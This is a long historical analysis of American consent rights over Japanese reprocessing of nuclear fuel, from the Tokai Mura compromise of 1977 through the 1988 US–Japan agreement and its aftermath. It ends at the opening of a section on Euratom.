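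Prime Minister Takeo Fukuda called Tokai Mura a "life and death" issue for Japan. The Japan Times' *U.S. withdrew opposition to Tokai plant* (2003) reports that Mike Mansfield, the new American ambassador, warned Carter that stopping the plant would damage relations and urged a quick compromise. Carter then promised Fukuda that he would personally see to a compromise. When the State Department drew up Carter's options at the end of July, all three let the plant start.

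### A finding about safeguards

Article VIII C of the 1968 agreement allowed Japan to reprocess American fuel once both governments had determined that the safeguards in Article XI "may be effectively applied". Smith, Holbrooke and Nye (1977) acknowledged in *Options Paper to the President on the Japanese Nuclear Reprocessing Facility* that American rights at the plant "relate exclusively to judging safeguards effectiveness". So the State Department privately accepted for Japan the narrow reading of American rights that India wanted for Tarapur.

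Gerard Smith, Carter's ambassador for non-proliferation, and his two colleagues would not say that safeguards would work if the plant ran at full scale. They proposed instead to make the finding under the clause for a limited amount of fuel and reserve judgement on the rest, so that Japan would have to ask again when that fuel ran out.

A limit of this kind can be defended on safeguards grounds. *Proposed Nuclear Trade Agreement with Japan*, Milhollin's 1988 testimony to a House committee, assumes that Tokai Mura extracted 6.7 kg of plutonium from each tonne of fuel. At that rate, the plant would separate about 1,400 kg a year at its full capacity of 210 tonnes, and a measurement error of 1 per cent could hide 14 kg, nearly two of the IAEA's significant quantities. The 99 tonnes that Japan eventually got would yield about 660 kg, and the same percentage error could hide less than one significant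 quantity.

But Smith and his colleagues didn't make this argument. They suggested about 70 tonnes because they thought Japan needed that much to prove that the plant worked. They also wanted Japan to declare plutonium fuel for ordinary reactors premature and to hold back a second, much larger reprocessing plant. Neither step had anything to do with whether inspectors could do their job at Tokai Mura. Washington could withhold a technical finding, and it used that power to bargain over Japan's energy policy.

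### Fourteen ways to run the plant

The Americans first asked whether the plant could run without producing pure plutonium. One way was coprocessing, which leaves some uranium mixed with the plutonium. A joint team of experts spent two weeks in Japan in June and July studying 14 technical alternatives, which it estimated would cost between $240 million and $2.2 billion.

Smith and his colleagues told Carter that none of the alternatives was foolproof. They wrote that coprocessing alone was not widely regarded as much of an extra obstacle to proliferation. A country that can run a reprocessing plant can also separate the mixture.

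Carter could insist that Japan convert the plant to coprocessing before it started, at a cost of $243 million to $400 million including debt and interest. Or he could let the plant start conventionally and have Japan try coprocessing later, for $241 million to $380 million. The costs were so close that the choice between these two depended on delay and politics. Early conversion might have voided the French contractor's warranties, and it would have looked unfair because the United States had never coprocessed fuel itself and was not asking the Europeans to do so. The third option was to run the plant conventionally as a test bed for better IAEA instruments, which would have cost only about $15 million but offered no alternative to ordinary reprocessing.

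Carter chose a conventional start followed by an experiment. His instructions, in the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to Secretary of State Vance*, also required Japan to separate only as much plutonium as its advanced reactor research needed, allow continuous IAEA inspection, and postpone any major move towards the second plant. That plant was to have a capacity of 1,500 tonnes, about seven times Tokai Mura's.

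When the negotiators met in Tokyo at the end of August, the Japanese asked to put off the decision on coprocessing for two years. In return they offered to delay a plant that would convert Tokai Mura's plutonium nitrate solution into solid oxide for fuel. Japan had already paid a West German firm $5 million of the plant's $15 million price. As designed, the plant could not have made mixed oxide, so building it would have suggested that Japan never meant to adopt coprocessing. The U.S. Embassy in Tokyo predicted in a telegram that the science minister would "take a beating" from his own officials over the concession, and that they would have to ask the Diet, Japan's parliament, for the money again in two years.

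The delay added little warning time, because the IAEA gives the same conversion time for plutonium oxide as for other plutonium compounds. Washington valued it as evidence that Japan would make a concession.

### Ninety-nine tonnes and the extensions

In September 1977 the two governments agreed that Tokai Mura could reprocess up to 99 tonnes of American-origin fuel over an initial period of two years. The State Department's briefing paper confirms the tonnage, and Costello confirms the period from declassified records. At capacity, the plant could have processed 420 tonnes in that time. Japan agreed to store the plutonium and to test coprocessing in a laboratory at the site. It would convert the main plant to coprocessing if the tests and an international study of fuel cycles then under way showed that the method was feasible and effective.

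The international study was the International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation (INFCE), which Carter had proposed to look for substitutes for conventional reprocessing. It found none that removed the risk. Meanwhile, the two governments extended the Tokai Mura arrangement to April 1980 and then to 30 April 1981. By November 1980 Japan had reprocessed only about 79 tonnes, but it planned to start on another 50 to 70 tonnes in January and would reach the limit by early March. The State Department feared that the plant might have to shut down mid-campaign, with "serious negative implications" for relations with Japan.

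The outgoing administration avoided this in its last days. Under the notes in the State Department's *Tokai-Mura Negotiations Text of Notes* (1981), Japan could reprocess 50 more tonnes if it made no move towards the second plant before 1 June 1981. The State Department had earlier considered offering 99 tonnes, which would have lasted until about the end of the year.

After Reagan relaxed American policy, the two governments signed a much looser settlement on 30 October 1981. Senator John Glenn had opposed making an exception for Japan, while Mansfield, still ambassador, called the American curbs a "thorn in the Japanese side", according to the National Security Archive's *US Japan negotiations over reprocessing plutonium use* (2019). The *Joint determination for reprocessing of special nuclear material of United States origin* (1981), in the United Nations Treaty Series, raised the limit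 to the plant's full capacity of 210 tonnes a year. It was to last until the two sides agreed on a long-term arrangement, which they meant to do by the end of 1984.

The new text also dropped the plan to convert the main plant to coprocessing. Japan would separate the plutonium as before and mix it with uranium afterwards, in the conversion plant. Inspectors still had to monitor pure plutonium in solution, so mixing at that stage did not achieve what Carter had first wanted.

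The tonnage limits did not stop Tokai Mura until at least late 1980, and from 1981 they were so high that they could hardly have done so. Milhollin put the plant's total output by the end of fiscal 1984 at about 180 tonnes of fuel, less than a single year's allowance under the new terms. The earlier limits did force Japan to return to negotiations, and each time Washington could ask again about safeguards and the second plant.

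### The MB-10 form

Tokai Mura took only a small part of Japan's spent fuel. The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) eventually delivered about 223 tonnes there and about 1,874 tonnes to Britain and France, according to TEPCO's *History and current status of reprocessing agreements*. Every shipment of American-origin fuel to Europe needed American permission. The Japanese requested it on a form called the MB-10 ("MB" stood for "material balance"), which identified a particular batch of fuel and stated where it would go and why.

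Before 1978, Washington granted the requests "almost as a matter of course", according to a 1979 law-review note quoted in Greenberg's *U.S. Law, Advance Consents for Reprocessing and the “Timely Warning” Standard* (2019). The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, obtained the files in January 1977 and found that officials had no written criteria for their decisions.

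The Carter administration introduced criteria for approval that year. It would approve a request only if the applicant had a clear need, meaning that its storage pools were so full that a reactor might have to shut down. The applicant also had to be trying to expand its storage, and the United States had to keep a veto over where the separated plutonium went. Joseph Nye, the State Department official who announced the policy, was asked about the ten-year contracts that Japan was negotiating with British and French reprocessors. He replied that he did not think "case-by-case and a 10-year contract are consistent".

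### The first case under the 1978 Act

TEPCO made the first request under the new statutory procedure. It wanted to send 126 fuel assemblies, about 24 tonnes, from its Fukushima station to Windscale in England. The Energy Department notified Congress on 17 August 1978 that it meant to approve the request. By the time the waiting period ended on 21 September, Representative Jonathan Bingham, who had helped write the Act, had complained to Carter, and the administration held back its decision. The hearings that followed, published as the House Committee on International Relations' *Nuclear Fuel Transfer for Reprocessing* (1979), show in detail how officials applied the test of need.

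TEPCO's pool had 820 positions, of which 118 were damaged. It held 151 spent assemblies, and the next refuelling would add 96, leaving 455 usable spaces. TEPCO read a Japanese regulation as requiring enough room to unload the reactor's whole core of 548 assemblies in an emergency, which left it 93 spaces short.

Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council pointed out that TEPCO had eight months to find 93 spaces, because it would not restart the reactor until June 1979. He said it could install denser racks in a quarter of the pool, repair the damaged positions or, in the spring, move fuel to a neighbouring reactor's pool. American utilities installed denser racks in a whole pool in about two weeks. The Energy Department answered that TEPCO probably would not begin installing the racks until June and needed to ship the fuel immediately to avoid delays and penalties. Cochran's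 argument was stronger, because the shortage, though real, depended on a schedule that TEPCO could have changed. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had split two to two over the request, with one member abstaining.

The department had also exempted the request from the full test of proliferation risk because, it said, the request concerned an established plant, although nobody had begun to build the new plant at Windscale that was to reprocess the fuel. After Bingham and Glenn objected, the department applied the full test and reached the same conclusion. The plant opened in 1994, more than fifteen years after officials had judged the risk.

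The second request was harder to justify because the Kansai Electric Power Company wanted to send 29 tonnes to La Hague in France although its pool had room. The company had signed the contract in 1975, had promised the local community that the fuel would leave, and faced financial penalties if it did not. Carter agreed to approve the shipment, even though it was the first request that plainly failed the test of need. As a new ground for consent, the administration would consider contracts signed before 1977 if the customer was helping to look for safer ways to deal with spent fuel. Nye presented this as a limited change, since only Japan, Switzerland, Sweden and Spain held such contracts.

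Bingham identified part of the reason. He asked the three witnesses whether the United States would have to be able to take customers' spent fuel to offer them an alternative to reprocessing, and whether it was still unable to do so, and all three nodded.

### What Washington approved and what it held up

Milhollin told Congress in 1988 that the United States had granted every request Japan had made for plutonium use. He was arguing against looser controls, so he had good reason to mention any refusal he knew of. He gave the approvals by weight, so their number has to be estimated. By late 1985 Japan had permission to send fuel containing 9.1 tonnes of plutonium to Britain and 8.9 tonnes to France. At about 9 tonnes of plutonium per 1,000 tonnes of fuel, that fuel weighed about 2,000 tonnes. If every request had been the size of the first two, Japan would have needed about 75 approvals. It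 probably needed fewer, because officials had begun giving "batch approvals" for several shipments at once.

Approvals were not always quick. The Fukushima request was still pending in October 1978, about six months after TEPCO had written to the Energy Department to justify it. The legal time limits did not apply to the final decision, though Milhollin said they were rigid and ensured quick reviews.

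The most useful delay came in the early 1980s, when Japan planned to bring 250 kg of separated plutonium home from France. It proposed to send the material through the Strait of Malacca, where pirates were active, on a freighter with one or two guards. This plan met the international guideline on protecting nuclear material. The United States withheld its consent until Japanese, American and French warships were ready to escort the freighter and satellites could observe it. The plutonium arrived in 1984.

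The case also shows the strength of the veto over the return of plutonium, which Washington had kept when it approved the fuel shipments. Critics had told Bingham's committee that it would be practically impossible to refuse plutonium to a customer who had already paid to have it separated. They may have been right, but Washington could still use the veto to insist on better protection.

### The argument over short permissions

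Japanese officials and companies objected to having to ask at all, as well as to the delays. Mansfield described the requests as a "rather embarrassing process" for Japan and expected a major confrontation if Washington ever withheld plutonium that Japan needed for its breeder programme. Japan had also agreed to pay 27 per cent of the construction costs of the new European plants and faced large penalties if its fuel did not arrive. Japanese utilities had to plan ten or twenty years ahead but could count on permission for only one shipment at a time. In 1979 Iwazo Kaneko, the science minister, asked Smith for "greater understanding".

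Smith agreed with him, and from 1979 pressed for approvals that would cover several years of reprocessing and breeder research in countries such as Japan. The United States would be able to interrupt these approvals only for a material breach. He thought Japan would reprocess whatever Washington did, and that obstruction would damage the alliance and reinforce America's reputation as an unreliable supplier.

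Gerald Oplinger, on the National Security Council staff, thought this gave away too much. "Nobody is hurting", he wrote in 1980, because the existing rules provided plenty of plutonium for research. He calculated that any one of the three large plants planned in Europe and Japan would produce more plutonium than all the world's breeder research could use, and that together they would leave a surplus of several hundred tonnes by 2000. The United States controlled more than half of the fuel that the new British and French plants could reprocess, and virtually all the fuel for Japan's second plant. Oplinger argued that the plants would become a doubtful investment if the United States used its consent rights strictly.

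In 1988 Milhollin estimated that the United States controlled more than 80 per cent of Japan's plutonium and that its share would not fall below 75 per cent until the next century. Because each request needed a new decision, Washington could demand better accounting or stronger guards as technology and risks changed. It could also refuse a request without breaching the agreement, even if nothing had gone wrong. He also credited American control over Swiss plutonium with helping to discourage Switzerland from selling South Africa a heavy-water plant.

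Washington could have blocked these large shares, but it never blocked a Japanese shipment. Kansai's approval had shown Japanese utilities as early as 1978 that they could expect consent even without a storage shortage. Deciding on each routine shipment separately therefore probably changed little except the paperwork and the waiting. Case-by-case approval mattered when Japan wanted to do something new and Washington wanted a specific condition, as at Tokai Mura in 1977 and with the plutonium shipment of 1984. Smith was right that the procedure was a poor way to stop reprocessing, but under his alternative Washington would have lost most of its chances to set conditions.

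Whether American pressure delayed the second plant is less clear. Japan held off major moves from 1977 into 1981, as it had promised, but by November 1980 it had formed a consortium to build the plant. Japan's Atomic Energy Research Institute had also concluded that the country did not need a second plant, so doubts at home may have slowed the project as much as American pressure did.

The two governments missed their target of 1984 for a long-term arrangement, and requests continued under the old rules. In January 1987 they agreed to replace the 1968 pact with one that gave Japan "blanket consent", according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. and Japan Reach Agreement to Update Nuclear Reprocessing Pact*.

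## The 1988 US–Japan agreement and consent given in advance

The blanket consent that Japan secured in January 1987 followed from a policy that Reagan announced in July 1981, his first year in office. He said that the United States would not "inhibit or set back civil reprocessing" in countries with advanced nuclear programmes, so long as it posed no proliferation risk. Greenberg recounts that the State Department applied this policy to the consent right in June 1982, when it said at a press conference that for some partners it would stop deciding request by request and grant approvals for the life of "specific, carefully defined programs". During the Carter administration, Gerard Smith had argued for something similar to this approach, known as programmatic consent. In September 1982, Ambassador Richard Kennedy told the Senate that Washington was offering Japan and the Euratom countries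 long-term arrangements for reprocessing. Other partners could expect advance consent only to send their spent fuel to Britain and France.

### Sweden, Norway and Finland

Before its 1988 agreement with Japan, the United States gave consent in advance in agreements with Sweden and Norway, which took effect in April 1984. Reagan sent Congress a similar agreement with Finland in May 1985. Each was to last thirty years, and in each the partner promised, as the 1978 Act required, to reprocess US-obligated fuel only if both parties agreed. But an "agreed minute" attached to each agreement gave US consent immediately, for the whole term, to reprocessing at La Hague in France and Sellafield (formerly Windscale) in Britain.

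The Swedish minute, which GAO reproduces, required Sweden to notify Washington of each shipment and confirm beforehand that the fuel would come under the American agreement with Euratom once it left Swedish jurisdiction. Most importantly, although the United States gave up its say over whether the French and British separated the plutonium, Sweden needed further American approval before anyone used the plutonium or sent it to Sweden or anywhere else. Either party could end the arrangement if, in its own judgement, exceptional circumstances of security or proliferation required this.

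GAO's lawyers found these consents lawful. Britain and France already had nuclear weapons, so reprocessing there brought no new country closer to a bomb and only added to the plutonium they had to guard. The lawyers did have concerns about the procedure. They saw no sign that anyone had consulted the Defense Department. The government had also published no notices in the Federal Register, and its statement on timely warning contained hardly any analysis.

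Senator Alan Cranston, two members of the House and six public interest organisations had already sued the officials responsible for the Swedish and Norwegian agreements. Greenberg was their lawyer, according to the heading of Judge Green's opinion in *Cranston v. Reagan* (1985), so his later history of the policy is also the losing side's account. The court dismissed the case in June 1985 as a "political question", meaning a dispute that judges leave to the President and Congress, and did not decide whether the 1978 Act allowed consent in advance. Nobody appealed. In practice, the dismissal meant that opponents would have to stop the next such agreement in Congress.

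### What Japan received

The United States and Japan signed the agreement on 4 November 1987, and Reagan sent it to Congress five days later. The 1968 agreement would have lasted until 2003, so nuclear trade did not depend on a new one. But Congress had told the President in 1978 to renegotiate the old agreements to meet the new standard, and Japan had little reason to accept stricter terms unless it got something in return.

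The new agreement formally strengthened the American right. The old clause required the two governments only to determine that safeguards would work. Article 5 of the new agreement allows reprocessing "if the parties agree" and doesn't limit either party's reasons for refusing. But Article 11 obliges both to give their agreement through separate arrangements on a "long-term, predictable and reliable basis". They did so in an implementing agreement that took effect at the same time, so the United States gained a general right to refuse but agreed not to use it for thirty years.

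GAO reprints the implementing agreement, which works through lists of facilities:

| Annex | Facilities listed | What the listing permits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Reprocessing and related plants, including Tokai Mura, Sellafield and La Hague | Reprocessing, other changes to the material, and storage |
| 2 | Other sites with separated plutonium, including the experimental reactors Fugen and Joyo | Storage of plutonium |
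| 3 | Power reactors | Shipment of spent fuel abroad to Annex 1 plants |
| 4 | Japanese plants planned or under construction | Nothing until Japan moves them to another annex |

Japan may also bring home the plutonium that the British and French plants recover, a step the Nordic minutes had left to a separate decision. Before each shipment of 2 kg or more, Japan must tell Washington in writing that the transport follows the guidelines in a fifth annex and describe the precautions. A smaller shipment needs separate consent, perhaps because the strictest international rules on protection begin at 2 kg. The general consents apply only if the recovered plutonium is or will be at a listed or otherwise designated facility, so Japan cannot use them to put plutonium at a site unknown to Washington.

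The procedure for new plants is the most generous part of the arrangement. If Japan completes a reprocessing plant that Annex 4 lists as planned, it sends the United States a notice with the plant's owner, location, capacity and starting date. The notice must also state that Japan and the IAEA have agreed on safeguards, that the physical protection meets the required standard, and that the safeguards follow a "safeguards concept" already agreed between Japan and the United States. The United States must answer within 30 days, and its answer "shall be limited to a statement that such notification has been received", so it cannot refuse or add a condition. Once the United States has acknowledged the notice, the plant may reprocess US-obligated fuel.

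Washington has some influence earlier, because it must agree to the safeguards concept. But both governments promise to work one out as soon as possible to avoid delaying the plant. If the IAEA then finds that it cannot apply the concept, the plant still goes on the list provisionally, as long as both governments are satisfied with the interim safeguards. Milhollin complained in his *Testimony* (1988) that the concept for reprocessing plants was too general to exclude anything. The concept allows for improved inspection techniques, for example, only if they avoid "undue interference in plant operation". And if a new plant will have essentially the same safeguards as one already on the list, Japan only has to say so and describe them. For a plant in a third country, however, both governments must agree before it joins the list.

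### The suspension clause

Either government may suspend its consent to prevent a significant increase in the risk of proliferation or in the threat to its own security. The cause must be an "exceptional case", such as withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) or a serious breach of the NPT, the agreement or IAEA safeguards. Even then, the government may act only in "the most extreme circumstances of exceptional concern" and at its highest level. It must first consult the other side about the facts and whether a suspension is needed. It must also weigh the economic effects, suspend as little as possible for as short a time as possible, and lift the suspension as soon as the situation allows. During a suspension, the two governments can still approve activities case by case.

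Sweden's minute had let either party act if it considered the circumstances exceptional, so the bar for Japan was far higher. Milhollin overstated the case in thinking that the clause had no legal significance because every example in it was a breach that would have entitled the United States to stop performing anyway. The words "such as" show that the list of examples is not complete, and the NPT itself allows one of them, withdrawal from the treaty, on three months' notice. If a new Japanese government announced its withdrawal, Washington would have grounds to suspend before anyone had diverted any plutonium.

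Milhollin's other point is harder to answer. Under the old agreement, the United States could decline a request without giving a reason, and Japan could not call the refusal a breach. To suspend the new consent, the United States has to show that something extreme has happened. Suspicion, or worry about weak accounting at one plant, would hardly be enough. Japan can dispute the American claim, treat the suspension as a breach and stop performing its own obligations.

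### Whether the 1978 Act allowed it

The Act's test of proliferation risk uses the risk at "the time that approval is requested" as its baseline. The test applies in full to new plants and to the return of plutonium to a non-nuclear-weapon state, and the agreement approved both in advance. The Departments of Energy and State made a single finding for the agreement's full thirty years, which raised the question of whether the Act allowed them to do so.

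Dante Fascell, the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, asked GAO whether the agreement's advance consent was lawful, and GAO answered on 29 February 1988. It first concluded, with visible reluctance, that approval could lawfully be given in advance. Congress had clearly expected officials to approve definite amounts of material over definite periods, but no provision required them to decide on each shipment separately or said which document the approval had to be in. However, an approval inside an agreement for cooperation would have to satisfy the rules for both agreements and subsequent arrangements, because otherwise a President could avoid the timely-warning test by putting the approval in an agreement instead of a subsequent arrangement.

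By this standard, the Japanese agreement failed in two ways. It contained the required guarantee of prior approval, but the implementing agreement had already given that approval, even for plants that did not yet exist. After that, the United States could only monitor Japan's activities and, in an extreme case, suspend consent.

The agreement also failed the timely-warning test. Officials approving a plant in 1987 that might open in 2005 would have had to know how fast Japan could make a weapon by then, how good the safeguards would be and how friendly the two countries would still be. GAO did not believe anyone could predict this "with any degree of confidence" over thirty years. Some of the necessary facts did not exist yet, because nobody had worked out safeguards for the future plants, chosen a route for the plutonium from Europe or designed the casks to carry it.

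GAO suggested a lawful way to give Japan more certainty. Section 131(a)(3) of the Atomic Energy Act allows the two governments to write the conditions for reprocessing into the agreement in advance. Japan would still request each approval, but the United States would decide faster because the terms were already settled. Congress would receive a report and the public would receive notice each time.

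The administration had several answers. In his message to Congress (Reagan Library, 1987), Reagan stressed that consent would last only while Japan's reprocessing and use of plutonium continued to meet the criteria in American law. The government's proliferation assessment argued that there was "no substantive difference" between promising to approve reprocessing under certain conditions and approving it subject to those conditions. It also denied that Congress would lose its oversight, since Congress had up to 90 days to examine an agreement for cooperation but only 15 for a subsequent arrangement.

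The claim that the two methods were equivalent is the weakest of these. Suppose that in the agreement's twentieth year American officials have doubts about a new plant but cannot agree on what to do. Under GAO's method the plant has to wait until they approve it, while under the implementing agreement it can start up unless they suspend the consent. Japan wanted the agreement largely because of this difference. Congress also could not learn anything from its single 90-day review in 1988 about a plant whose design was still unfinished.

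The administration had a better case on timely warning. It admitted in its analysis that Japan had enough material for a bomb and most of the necessary skills. But it argued that to build one, Japan would have to redirect key people and obtain special equipment and production facilities that it could not get at home, and that the United States would notice. GAO accepted that Japan lacked this equipment. Milhollin repeated his argument about Tarapur, that a country could make a weapon from plutonium oxide long before the IAEA reported a diversion. But his argument assumes that the country has already finished its preparations, and the administration's claim was that the United States would notice Japan making them. That claim was reasonable for Japan in 1987, but no analysis of Japanese industry in the 1980s could make it more than a guess about Japan in 2017.

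Greenberg goes further than GAO and doubts that the Act allows any long-term consent in advance. The Act refers to "subsequent" arrangements made "under" an agreement, which suggests that they come later and are separate from it. Before 1978, the law prohibited retransfers "except as specified in the agreement", but Congress deleted those words. He also asks how an agreement that permits reprocessing for its whole term differs from one that contains no consent right. In the Nordic agreements, the difference is that Washington kept control of the plutonium. In the Japanese agreement, it is only the lists, the notices and the suspension clause.

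However, GAO's own compromise of quick individual approvals would have given Japan less of the predictability it needed than GAO claimed. The final decision had no legal deadline, so a Japanese utility about to pay for a plant would still have faced the risk that a future President would delay or refuse approval. Milhollin would have preferred to drop the blanket approval, but if Congress kept it, he wanted each new Japanese plant to pass the section 131 test before it joined the list. This would have given certainty to the operators of existing plants while letting Washington assess each new plant once there was a specific case to consider.

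### The objections inside the government

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission opposed the agreement, partly because the agreement approved the use of plutonium in future plants. Milhollin quotes the commission's concern that 200 to 300 kg of plutonium "could remain unaccounted for each year". That is 25 to 37 of the IAEA's significant quantities a year. The measurements would be too imprecise to rule out theft, but the unaccounted-for plutonium would not be evidence that any had been stolen. The commission also questioned whether an exchange of notes was enough to assure the United States that its material at a new plant would stay in peaceful use.

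GAO records that the Secretary of Defense also opposed the agreement. Milhollin identifies him as Caspar Weinberger, who had left office in November 1987. The Pentagon was partly concerned about theft. The agreement required physical protection inside Japan to follow an IAEA guideline, but the Pentagon had recently told Congress that a foreign country's assurance that it followed this guideline did not always show that its protection was adequate. The agreement set its own, stricter rules for international flights.

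Neither objection could stop the agreement, because the law gave Defense and the commission only a right to be consulted. The Departments of State and Energy and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency all supported it. The departments that most wanted good relations with Japan therefore controlled American consent.

### The vote in the Senate

In December 1987, majorities of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee (15 members) and the House Foreign Affairs Committee (23 members) told Reagan that the agreement did not comply with the law. They asked him to renegotiate it or to resubmit it with a formal exemption from the requirements it failed to meet.

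With an exemption, the agreement would have needed the approval of both houses of Congress. But Reagan had certified that it met every requirement, and he did not change his mind, so it would take effect automatically unless its opponents got Congress to pass a law against it.

Opponents of the Japanese agreement also needed more votes than in the Tarapur dispute. In 1980 a simple majority in each house could have blocked Carter's fuel shipments. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* that Congress could not overturn executive decisions without sending the President a bill to sign or veto, and in 1985 Congress amended the Atomic Energy Act to comply. Opponents therefore had to pass a joint resolution through both houses and, if Reagan vetoed it, pass it again with two-thirds majorities.

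On 21 March 1988 the Senate rejected the resolution of disapproval by 53 votes to 30, according to Voteview's *100th Congress > Senate > Vote 486* (1988). With the same 83 senators voting, passing the resolution would have taken 42 votes and overriding a veto 56. The 53 senators did not necessarily all think the agreement lawful, since some may have wanted to avoid a quarrel with Japan. But by letting it stand, Congress made any later legal challenge harder. Greenberg conceded in 2019 that a court would probably uphold consent in advance, both because judges deferred to government agencies on unclear laws and because Congress had gone along with the policy for so long. In 2024 the Supreme Court overruled the doctrine of deference he cited, but his second reason still applies. A new plaintiff would also have to persuade a court that this was not a political question.

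### From aircraft to ships

The consent needed revision almost as soon as it took effect in July 1988. The agreement required that plutonium from Europe travel by air, which the Pentagon considered safer from attack. But members of Congress insisted on a cask that would survive a crash, and nobody had designed one suitable for regular shipments. Each shipment would carry about 300 pounds of plutonium oxide powder, which could cause cancer in many people if an accident scattered it over a town.

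That summer the administration decided in principle to allow ships instead. A group of senators and representatives protested in a letter of 4 August, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission filed with Bradburne's *Briefing on Japanese Subsequent Arrangement* (1988). They quoted a Pentagon study from March that found a ship would be "accessible and vulnerable throughout the voyage" and recommended sea transport only if air transport proved impossible. They argued that approval for several years of voyages would violate section 131 because the terrorist threat at sea changed quickly. They wanted Washington to review the security of each shipment and to be able to stop it.

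The administration sent Congress the change on 20 September. The Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988) reports that it used a procedure that gave Congress 15 days to object instead of the usual 90. Congress had approved the agreement after the administration agreed to send the plutonium by air, according to the same report. Critics of the change included Representative Howard Wolpe, a plaintiff in the Cranston case.

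This episode supports GAO's argument about prediction better than speculation about 2017 does. Officials had found that the arrangements would be safe for thirty years, but they had to change a central one after about two months. The episode also shows how the United States could keep a veto while giving blanket consent. The parties could amend the transport guidelines only by agreement, so when a specific condition the United States had written into the text proved impractical, Japan needed American approval to switch to ships.

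### The voyage of the Akatsuki Maru

Japan used the new permission in 1992. The freighter *Akatsuki Maru* left Cherbourg on 7 November with plutonium for the Monju breeder reactor, and more than a dozen countries officially protested, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Plutonium-Laden Freighter Arrives in Japan*. The ship reached Japan in January 1993 with 1.7 tonnes of plutonium oxide, almost seven times the 1984 cargo and more than 200 significant quantities.

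Before the ship sailed, Japan had to send Washington a transport plan with a threat assessment and emergency preparations. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1993) reports that six American agencies reviewed the plan and found that it met the agreement's requirements. The two governments negotiated safety improvements and tracked the ship together, and an armed Japanese vessel escorted it. GAO judged that the ship met or exceeded international standards, though American officials still worried about terrorism.

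To stop the shipment, according to GAO, Washington would now have had to determine that the transfer threatened national security and would significantly increase the risk of proliferation. In 1984 it had simply withheld its consent until warships were available. The practical result in 1992 was still similar, because Japan wanted American cooperation on a two-month voyage past several hostile governments and accepted changes to the plan to get it. The United States kept its influence over how the plutonium was transported, but had largely given up the decision on whether to allow the shipment.

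GAO also warned that the agreement could serve as a precedent. Milhollin had predicted in 1988 that other countries with American fuel would expect the same treatment, and South Korea later demanded it.

### Plutonium in store and a plant that was late

In 1988 Milhollin expected Japan to separate about 40 tonnes of plutonium by 1995 and perhaps more than 80 by 2000, while its reactors would need only about 10. His totals were too high, since Japan's stock has never reached 50 tonnes, but he was right that Japan would separate much more than it could use. Monju leaked sodium in 1995 and hardly ran again before the government decided in 2016 to close it. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, most of the ordinary reactors that might have burned plutonium stood idle for years.

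Japan, which publishes its holdings annually, had about 44 tonnes of separated plutonium at the end of 2024, or some 5,500 significant quantities, although not all of it is US-obligated. Less than 9 tonnes was in Japan, and the rest was still in Britain and France. When the *Akatsuki Maru* docked, Japan planned to bring home 30 tonnes over the next decade. Its permission to import the plutonium proved much less useful than either side had expected because it had so few reactors in which to use it.

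The second reprocessing plant, which Carter had tried to postpone, became the Rokkasho plant in northern Japan. Construction began in 1993, with completion planned for 1997. The operators ran tests with real spent fuel from 2006 but had trouble turning the liquid waste into glass, and after Fukushima the plant had to pass a new safety review. In August 2024 its owner postponed completion for the 27th time, to the financial year ending in March 2027. American objections had little to do with these delays, and the 1988 agreement had left Washington almost no formal means of causing them.

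The United States appears never to have suspended its consent. This is weak evidence about whether the clause works, because Japan has remained an ally and an NPT member in good standing, and nothing close to an "exceptional case" has occurred. The main American worry was Japan's growing stock of unused plutonium, which would have been very hard to present as an extreme circumstance because the agreement does not limit how much Japan may store.

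### Pressure without a veto

The agreement's first thirty years ended in July 2018. It continued automatically, but since then either government has been able to end it with six months' notice. Ending it would also end the advance consent, because the implementing agreement lasts exactly as long as the main one. The United States therefore regained a way to withdraw its approval without having to prove anything about Japan's conduct. But termination is a crude tool, because it would put all nuclear trade with a close ally at risk, while a suspension could in principle affect a single plant.

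Two weeks after the extension, Japan's Atomic Energy Commission announced that Japan would reduce its plutonium stock and not let it exceed the existing level of about 47 tonnes. Japan would also allow only as much reprocessing as its reactors needed for fuel. American officials had been urging Japan to address the stock, and the timing makes it likely that they had some effect. But Japan had other reasons too. Its neighbours, especially China, complained about the plutonium, and because so few reactors could burn it, a promise not to separate more than they needed was easy to defend at home.

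Japan's 2018 policy resembles Carter's demand at Tokai Mura that Japan separate only the plutonium it needed. Carter could back his demand with a limit on tonnage, but Japan set the 2018 limit itself. Japan decides how much fuel its reactors need, and it can change the policy without asking the United States.

Informal pressure has therefore preserved some American influence over Japan's plutonium, but it has not replaced the formal right. How much the United States lost is debatable. When it still decided each request, it approved them all, so the critics of 1988 probably overestimated what the old right would have prevented in Japan's case. Congress and the public lost more, because the old procedure gave them notice before a new plant could reprocess American fuel. Diplomats can press Japan in private, and people outside the two governments may never learn of the request or the answer.

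The pressure has also never had to stop Japan from doing something it was ready to do, but the Rokkasho plant may change that. The plant is designed to reprocess 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year, which would yield about 8 tonnes of plutonium, almost as much as Japan now keeps on its own territory. If Japan ran the plant at full capacity even though its reactors could not burn that much plutonium, American officials could only try persuasion, invoke a suspension clause written for emergencies, or threaten to end the entire agreement.

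## Euratom and the partner that would not accept a veto

Japan's agreements with the United States had always included some American right over reprocessing, but Western Europe's had not. Six countries founded Euratom in 1957 to develop nuclear power together, secure their supply of fuel and keep civil material out of weapons. By 1995 Euratom had the same fifteen members as the European Union, and the European Commission, the Union's executive, negotiates on Euratom's behalf. Two members, France and Britain, had nuclear weapons and ran the plants that reprocessed spent fuel from Japan and other countries.

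### The early agreements

The United States and Euratom concluded agreements in 1958 and 1960 and amended them several times until 1973. Neither required American consent before a European plant reprocessed US-obligated fuel. GAO's *Proposed U.S.-EURATOM Agreement* (1996) explains this only by noting that the agreements predated the 1978 Act. But India's 1963 agreement and Japan's 1968 agreement also predated it, and both had a reprocessing clause. Euratom's own inspectors are probably a better explanation. Under the Indian and Japanese clauses, reprocessing depended on whether safeguards would work, and Washington had accepted from the start that Euratom would safeguard its members' civil plants itself. The Eisenhower administration also wanted European integration to succeed, and a veto over the new Community's fuel would not have helped.

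Euratom needed US consent, case by case, before it sent US-obligated material to a third country. But member states didn't have to tell the United States when they shipped such material to one another or changed its form. Plutonium from American fuel could go from La Hague to a fuel factory in West Germany, and no American official had to approve the shipment or know about it.

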